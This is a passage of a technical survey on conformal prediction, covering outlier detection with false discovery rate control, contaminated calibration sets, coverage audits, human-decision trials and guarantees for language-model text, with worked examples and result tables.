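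They tested this on seven benchmark datasets, using an isolation forest (a standard outlier detection model) and BH with Storey's correction. One in ten test points was an outlier, and the target FDR was 20%. To imitate practitioners who each have one calibration set, they split the data repeatedly and computed each split's FDR by averaging over 100 test sets. The table shows the FDR that 90% of these practitioners would stay below, and the average power, or the share of outliers flagged.

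| Dataset | 90th-percentile FDR, standard | 90th-percentile FDR, corrected | Mean power, standard | Mean power, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| KDDCup99 | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Credit card | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Cover | 29.7% | 14.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
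| ALOI | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the credit card data, the correction lowers the FDR of an unlucky practitioner to about the target, but misses one in ten of the frauds that the standard method would catch. That seems a reasonable trade for a bank that will use one calibration set for years. On the digits data, the correction loses more than three quarters of the detections. Bates and colleagues leave the choice to practitioners. Judging by the table, it appears to depend heavily on how well the model separates outliers from inliers.

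FDR control does not limit how many outliers a method misses, so a short or empty list does not show that the data are free of outliers. In the last row, for ALOI, a collection of object images, both methods met the FDR target but their power rounded to 0.000.

Even with corrected p-values, the FDR is an average over future test sets. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, instead bound the share of false flags in the actual list. Because the joint distribution of inlier p-values doesn't depend on the data, they can simulate it and find a curve that, with probability 90% for example, lies above the true share at every threshold at once. An analyst can therefore choose the threshold after looking at the data. With FDR control, switching from a 5% target to 10% because the first found few outliers would invalidate the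 guarantee. In the paper's experiments, the bounds were substantially tighter than earlier ones.

### Outliers hidden in the calibration set

All these guarantees require a calibration set without outliers, but a bank's "legitimate" payments probably include some undetected frauds. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that such contamination usually makes the test too cautious.

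Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration payments are hidden frauds, and the model is good enough to give them the 30 highest scores. A new payment gets a p-value of at most 0.01 only if no more than nine calibration payments score above it. A legitimate payment must then outscore all 970 legitimate calibration payments and most of the hidden frauds. The probability of this is at most 1/971, or about 0.1%, instead of the intended 1%. But the hidden frauds also make new frauds harder to detect. If new frauds come from the same distribution as the hidden ones, only 10 in 31, or about 32%, will rank high enough. With a clean calibration set, the same model would catch all of them.

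In general, with n₀ inliers and n₁ hidden outliers in the calibration set, Bashari and colleagues prove that the probability of flagging an inlier is at most

α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F),

where F is the expected share of hidden outliers that score no higher than the cutoff. The test is cautious whenever F is below 1 − α, which means that hidden outliers exceed the cutoff more often than a fraction α of the time. The reverse can happen if the model is poor or if an adversary designs frauds to look more ordinary than real payments. However, F cannot exceed 1, so the error rate cannot exceed α × (1 + n₁/(n₀ + 1)). In the example, this is 1.03% instead of 1%. For a single test, the main danger of modest contamination is therefore missed outliers, not false alarms.

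Deleting all the highest-scoring calibration points would remove some unusual inliers along with the outliers. The calibration set would then look more ordinary than the population, and new inliers would get p-values that are too small. Bashari and colleagues propose Label-Trim, which has a human label the highest-scoring points, 50 in most of their experiments, and deletes only the confirmed outliers. They prove that the error rate exceeds α by at most about 1/n₀ under the usual condition that any remaining outliers tend to score high. The proof allows at most α(n + 1) labels, so using 50 labels with a 1% target requires at least 4,999 calibration points. In tests on one dataset, the error rate stayed below the target even with more labels than the proof allows.

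The researchers tested the method on six image datasets, with CIFAR-10 photographs as inliers and images from other collections, such as handwritten digits and textures, as outliers. With 3% contamination and a 1% target error rate, the standard method flagged only 0.5% of inliers. Label-Trim flagged 1.0% and had 1.52 times the standard method's power, close to the 1.55 times that a clean calibration set would give. Deleting the top 3% without labels raised the error rate to 2.7%. Labelling 50 random points and calibrating only on the inliers among them found no outliers, because the smallest possible p-value is then about 0.02, which is above the 1% target.

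Label-Trim performs less well when the labeling budget is too small to cover all the hidden outliers. At 5% contamination, it had 1.79 times the standard method's power, compared with 1.96 times for a clean set. It also requires someone who can tell outliers from inliers by looking at them, which is easier with photographs than with payments.

### Random splits, choice of model and outliers in groups

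The list of flags also depends on how the bank divides its clean data between training and calibration, so two analysts with the same data can flag different payments. *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values* (Bashari, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) reduces this variation by repeating the analysis over several random splits and averaging the results. Averaging p-values would require a correction that makes outliers harder to detect, so the method uses e-values instead. Larger e-values mean stronger evidence, and their averages remain valid even when the analyses are dependent. In each split, a point below the cutoff gets an e-value of zero, and a point above it gets a larger e-value when fewer calibration points are above the cutoff. The method then applies a version of BH to each point's average e-value, which controls the FDR.

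In simulations with ten splits, the new method's flags varied less than those of AdaDetect, a strong method that relies on one split. It sometimes found more outliers than AdaDetect when they were easy to detect, but it found fewer when they were hard to detect. It also takes more computing because each split needs its own model.

A more serious problem arises when analysts try several models and keep the one that flags the most points. Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022), in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, found that this severely inflates the error rate. Their method uses known outliers, such as confirmed frauds, to choose a model automatically while keeping each p-value valid. The proof of FDR control for ordinary conformal p-values does not directly apply to these p-values, so they use a different procedure to control the FDR across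 many test points.

Sometimes a group of points is unusual as a whole even though no single point is unusual enough to flag. In particle physics, for example, a slight excess of high scores among 10,000 collisions may show that some are of a new kind without showing which. Sesia and two coauthors handle such cases with closed testing, which tests whether each subset of the points could consist entirely of inliers. If the largest subset that passes has 9,600 of the 10,000 collisions, the analyst can conclude, at a confidence level such as 90%, that at least 400 are outliers. Shortcuts avoid testing every subset separately. The method gives a similar lower bound for any smaller group, even one the analyst chose after seeing the data.

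On simulated collisions from the 2020 LHC Olympics, a data analysis contest, these counts were more informative than the number of points BH flagged individually. Another experiment used outliers that an adversary selected to resemble inliers. For each outlier, the adversary drew three inliers and kept the one nearest to the decision boundary of a detection model. Each one looked ordinary, but as a group their scores were too similar. A more flexible test that estimates the shape of the score distribution detected these outliers, which five common tests could not. An investigator would then know that the batch contains outliers, and roughly the minimum number, but would still have to find them by other means.

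## What do these guarantees add to checking and auditing a model?

Sesia's methods aim to make black-box models "more transparent, reliable, and scientifically defensible", according to his USC Marshall profile. They contribute most directly to reliability, because they bound how often a model errs. Sesia (2023) motivated the methods in a talk abstract by noting that deep neural networks are prone to overconfidence and that their errors can have serious consequences in driving, medicine and business.

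These guarantees offer only a narrow kind of transparency. If a model returns "pneumonia or heart failure", the doctor learns that the model can't rule out either diagnosis, but not what in the scan led to that answer. A model that relies on an irrelevant cue, such as the brand of the scanner, can still have valid 90% coverage as long as the cue stays as informative as it was in the calibration set.

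Another part of Sesia's work, on knockoffs, is mainly meant to provide scientific defensibility. Suppose a geneticist trains a neural network to predict cholesterol from thousands of genetic variants and wants to know which variants matter. As Sesia's *Research Overview* explains, the method generates a synthetic copy of each variant that resembles the original but is unrelated to the trait. The copies serve as negative controls, since their importance scores show how high a useless variable can score by luck. If 40 variants outscore their copies by some margin and three copies outscore their originals by as much, the estimated share of false discoveries is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%. Using this estimate to choose the margin controls the false discovery rate, whatever model produced the scores. But the user must know the distribution of the variables well enough to imitate it, which is more realistic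 in genetics than in most fields. A selected variant also may not be a cause, since environmental conditions can create real but irrelevant associations.

### What an auditor can measure

An auditor can check a coverage claim without seeing inside the model. She can ask how the developer drew the calibration cases and whether they came from the population the model will serve. She can also ask for evidence that the developer fixed the error level and nonconformity score before seeing the calibration results. With 1,000 calibration cases, the true coverage of a 90% method varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. A developer who tried 20 separate calibration sets and kept the one with the lowest cutoff would typically get only about 88% coverage.

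The auditor can then measure coverage on fresh labelled cases. In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) recommend testing coverage despite the theorem, because the data may not be exchangeable and the software may contain errors. If true coverage is 90%, the observed figure on 1,000 independent cases has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. About 95% of such audits would find coverage between 88.1% and 91.9%, so a result of 89% is no cause for concern. A result of 87% would be concerning, although an unlucky calibration set could produce it without any mistake.

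Checking coverage for each group takes more data than checking it overall. Bellotti and Zhao give an example in which coverage is 89.5% overall, but 94% for men and 85% for women. If the audit includes 500 women, the standard error for their group is 1.3 points, so a five-point shortfall from the 90% target is clear evidence of a problem. With 50 women, the standard error is 4.2 points, and the same shortfall could easily be due to chance. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 groups at the 5% level will get one false alarm on average if every group has 90% coverage.

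The auditor may not know which groups to examine. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a classifier to predict from a case's features whether its prediction set will contain the truth. If coverage were 90% for everyone, no classifier could do better on average than always predicting a 90% chance.

In the earlier hospital example, coverage was 97.5% for four fifths of patients and 60% for the rest. Predicting a 90% chance of coverage for every patient gives an average squared error of 0.09. A classifier that recognises the two groups lowers this to 0.0675. The difference, 0.0225, is the average squared gap between each patient's coverage and 90%. A weaker classifier would give a smaller difference, so the method gives a lower bound on this gap, apart from sampling error, and finding no difference does not prove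 that coverage is equal.

All these results describe the population that supplied the fresh cases. They can't show what coverage will be after the next shift, or in a group with only a handful of cases. They also don't measure how much harm the errors do, since a missed cancer counts the same as a missed cold.

Bellotti and Zhao suggest monitoring for shifts with conformal test martingales. These work like a gambler who starts with one unit of play money and bets that new cases will not look exchangeable with the old ones. If the data are exchangeable, the chance that the money ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%. A large fortune is therefore evidence of a shift, though this warning can only come after the shift has begun.

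Once a model has started to fail, a small batch of new labels can show where. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use some of these labels to train an "audit model", which predicts whether the old model's answer is right. Suppose the old model classifies a payment as fraudulent and the audit model estimates a 70% chance that this is correct. The method assigns probabilities of 0.7 to fraud and 0.3 to no fraud. It then calibrates prediction sets on the remaining labels.

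This guarantees average coverage in the new population without assuming anything about how it differs from the old one. A second version guarantees coverage separately for cases that the audit model rates as reliable and unreliable. Sesia and his coauthors, two of whom work at the bank Capital One, give fraud detection as an example because fraudsters keep changing tactics to avoid detection, and each change would require new labels.

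Bellotti and Zhao also see conformal prediction as a way to demonstrate reliability to regulators, and mention the European Union's AI Act. They do not identify a provision of the Act that a coverage guarantee would satisfy.

### Do people decide better with prediction sets?

Valid coverage is of little use if the prediction sets don't help people make better decisions. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether they do in a preregistered randomised trial. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of named entity in Wikipedia sentences. For each task, 50 people got no help, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers calibrated the sets to match the coverage of the top-three lists.

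People with conformal sets were 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations more accurate than people with top-three lists on all three tasks (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). They were not consistently faster. On the Reddit comments, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-three lists, although the conformal sets contained the right answer slightly less often. Their advantage was that they were shorter on average and their length indicated how sure the model was. With longer sets at the same target coverage, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

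The model alone was right on 67.2% of the comments, so participants would have done better by always accepting its first answer. This was also true of the Wikipedia task, but not of the photographs. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang and Kamali (2024) compared prediction sets with the single top answer and a fixed list in a large online experiment. For easy images, prediction sets were no better than either alternative, and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on images unlike the training data, especially when they were small.

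A second trial casts doubt on equalized coverage as a standard of fairness. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) collected 30,000 responses from 600 people. They measured how much prediction sets raised the odds of a correct answer for each group of people depicted in the data. The table shows the largest increase divided by the smallest, so a value of 1 means all groups benefited equally.

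| Task | Ordinary sets | Sets with equalized coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation from photographs, by age group | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from biographies, by gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from speech, by gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equalizing coverage made the benefits less equal in every task. In the speech task, ordinary sets raised the odds by 34% for recordings of women and 36% for recordings of men. With equalized coverage, the increases were 43% and 12%. This is probably because equalizing coverage lengthens the sets for the group that is harder for the model, and people do worse with longer sets. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set sizes instead.

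That would mean accepting more misses for the harder group, which may be a bad trade in medicine. Participants also had to choose a single answer with no further information, whereas a doctor who sees a long list can order another test. Some results for individual groups were not statistically significant, but the pattern was the same in all three tasks. This pattern is a reason to test methods such as AFCP, which lengthens the sets of underserved groups, with the people who will use them.

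### The case against marginal coverage

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that a coverage guarantee does not determine what a user should do. They discuss a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions from photographs. Suppose a referral to a specialist is worthwhile if the chance of melanoma exceeds 5%. The prediction set "psoriasis or melanoma" could be the same whether that chance is 1% or 40%. A calibrated probability would be enough to decide on a referral, at least if the doctor has no relevant information that the model lacks. But Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of classes.

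Cotton's *Marginally Useful* (2026) makes the most precise version of the criticism, aimed at the common method for numerical predictions, which adds the same margin of error to every forecast. Suppose a company forecasts delivery times. Half of days are easy, with errors spread evenly between −1 and +1 hour, and half are hard, with errors spread evenly between −3 and +3 hours. With plenty of calibration data, the 90% margin is 2.4 hours. This covers every delivery on easy days but only 80% on hard days, even if the company knows in advance which days will be hard.

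Cotton measures the cost by the log score, the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to what happened. If every forecast uses the same distribution of errors, its average score falls short of the best possible one by exactly

I(R; X),

the mutual information between the forecast error R and the features X. This is how much the features reveal about the error once the forecast is known. In the delivery example it is about 0.32. A gambler who knew which days were hard, and could bet at odds set from the pooled errors, could increase his money by about 37% per bet in the long run. More calibration data would not reduce this gap. Cotton also quotes Ben Recht's complaint that conformal validity "almost invites you to use garbage prediction functions".

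Conformal prediction can avoid this problem with a better score. If the company divides each error by the typical error for that kind of day, the margins become 0.9 and 2.7 hours. Coverage is then 90% on both kinds of day, and the average margin falls from 2.4 hours to 1.8. Cotton accepts that the result does not apply to such methods, but attributes the gain to the estimate of how large errors will be, which does not come from conformal calibration.

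Defenders largely agree on this division of labour. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes conformal prediction as a way to build on a model the user already trusts, rather than to solve the prediction problem again. On this view, one should judge the model by its accuracy and use the conformal step to check its uncertainty estimates.

Others reply by connecting coverage to decisions. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) looks for the action with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution the coverage guarantee allows. This suits a cautious doctor, who would refer every patient whose prediction set includes melanoma, but it may lead to many unnecessary referrals. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) acknowledges a gap between progress on methods and their practical impact. It attributes the gap to predictions rarely being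 the end goal, and proposes controlling the effects of decisions directly.

The criticism is convincing against fixed-width intervals presented as complete forecasts. It is weaker against the classification score of Romano, Sesia and Candès, which gives harder cases larger prediction sets. It does not apply to outlier detection, where the user wants to limit false alarms. Cotton includes conformal p-values and making shortlists among the uses for which the method is often ideal.

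### Guarantees for generated text

A language model's answer has no short list of alternatives to put in a prediction set, and several different wordings may be correct. Sesia writes in *Research Overview* that he is "beginning to explore" distribution-free methods for these models. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024), an early contribution by Huang, Sesia and colleagues, proposed a test for measures of a model's uncertainty. A measure is rank-calibrated if answers with lower uncertainty are better on average. Researchers can use this test to compare measures on different scales, such as one that runs from 0 to 1 and one with no upper limit.

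The rank-calibration error compares the ranking of answers by uncertainty with their ranking by average quality. Suppose a third of answers have low uncertainty and are right 90% of the time, a third have medium uncertainty and are right 50% of the time, and a third have high uncertainty and are right 70% of the time. The low-uncertainty group is ranked correctly, but the other two are swapped, so each is off by a third of the ranking. The error is the average over all three groups, 2/9, or about 0.22. An error of zero would mean that the ranking is right, but it would not show how often the answers are wrong.

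Conformal methods can limit the error rate of a model's answers by removing text. One approach, which John Cherian discusses in a talk abstract, splits an answer into claims and deletes those that look doubtful. It uses answers that people have already checked to set the cutoff so that, for example, 90% of filtered answers contain no false claim. Deleting everything would also satisfy this guarantee, so it also matters how much useful text remains. Cherian warns that guarantees from methods with few assumptions often don't match what practitioners need.

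*Conformal Prediction* (Cresswell, 2025) describes a similar method for summaries. Experts mark the important sentences in a set of documents, and a language model scores every sentence for importance. The method then sets a cutoff that keeps all the important sentences in, say, 90% of documents. If the important sentences in a medical record score 0.7 and 0.9, a cutoff of 0.7 or lower keeps both. The summary copies the sentences that score at or above the cutoff, so it can't contain invented ones.

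Cresswell also applies the idea to AI agents that fail at a task. Early attempts to identify the exact step that caused the failure were right about 9% of the time. A conformal method instead returns a continuous stretch of steps that contains the decisive error at a chosen rate. It narrowed the search to 20–30% of the steps, which would leave an auditor 20 to 30 steps to read in a 100-step log.

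These guarantees require exchangeable data, which *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) calls the sole assumption of conformal inference. For a chatbot, this means that if someone shuffled a new prompt in with the calibration prompts, no one could tell which was new. This is plausible if the developer draws the calibration prompts at random from last week's traffic and next week's users ask the same kinds of question.

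Users who adapt to the model break this condition. If a chatbot handles simple legal questions well, people may start to bring it harder ones. Someone who gets a poor answer may rephrase the question, so the next prompt depends on the model's last output. An attacker can keep trying until a false claim passes the filter. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, independent of the others, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. The attacker would then use the prompt that worked, and a low average error rate on ordinary prompts offers no protection against it.
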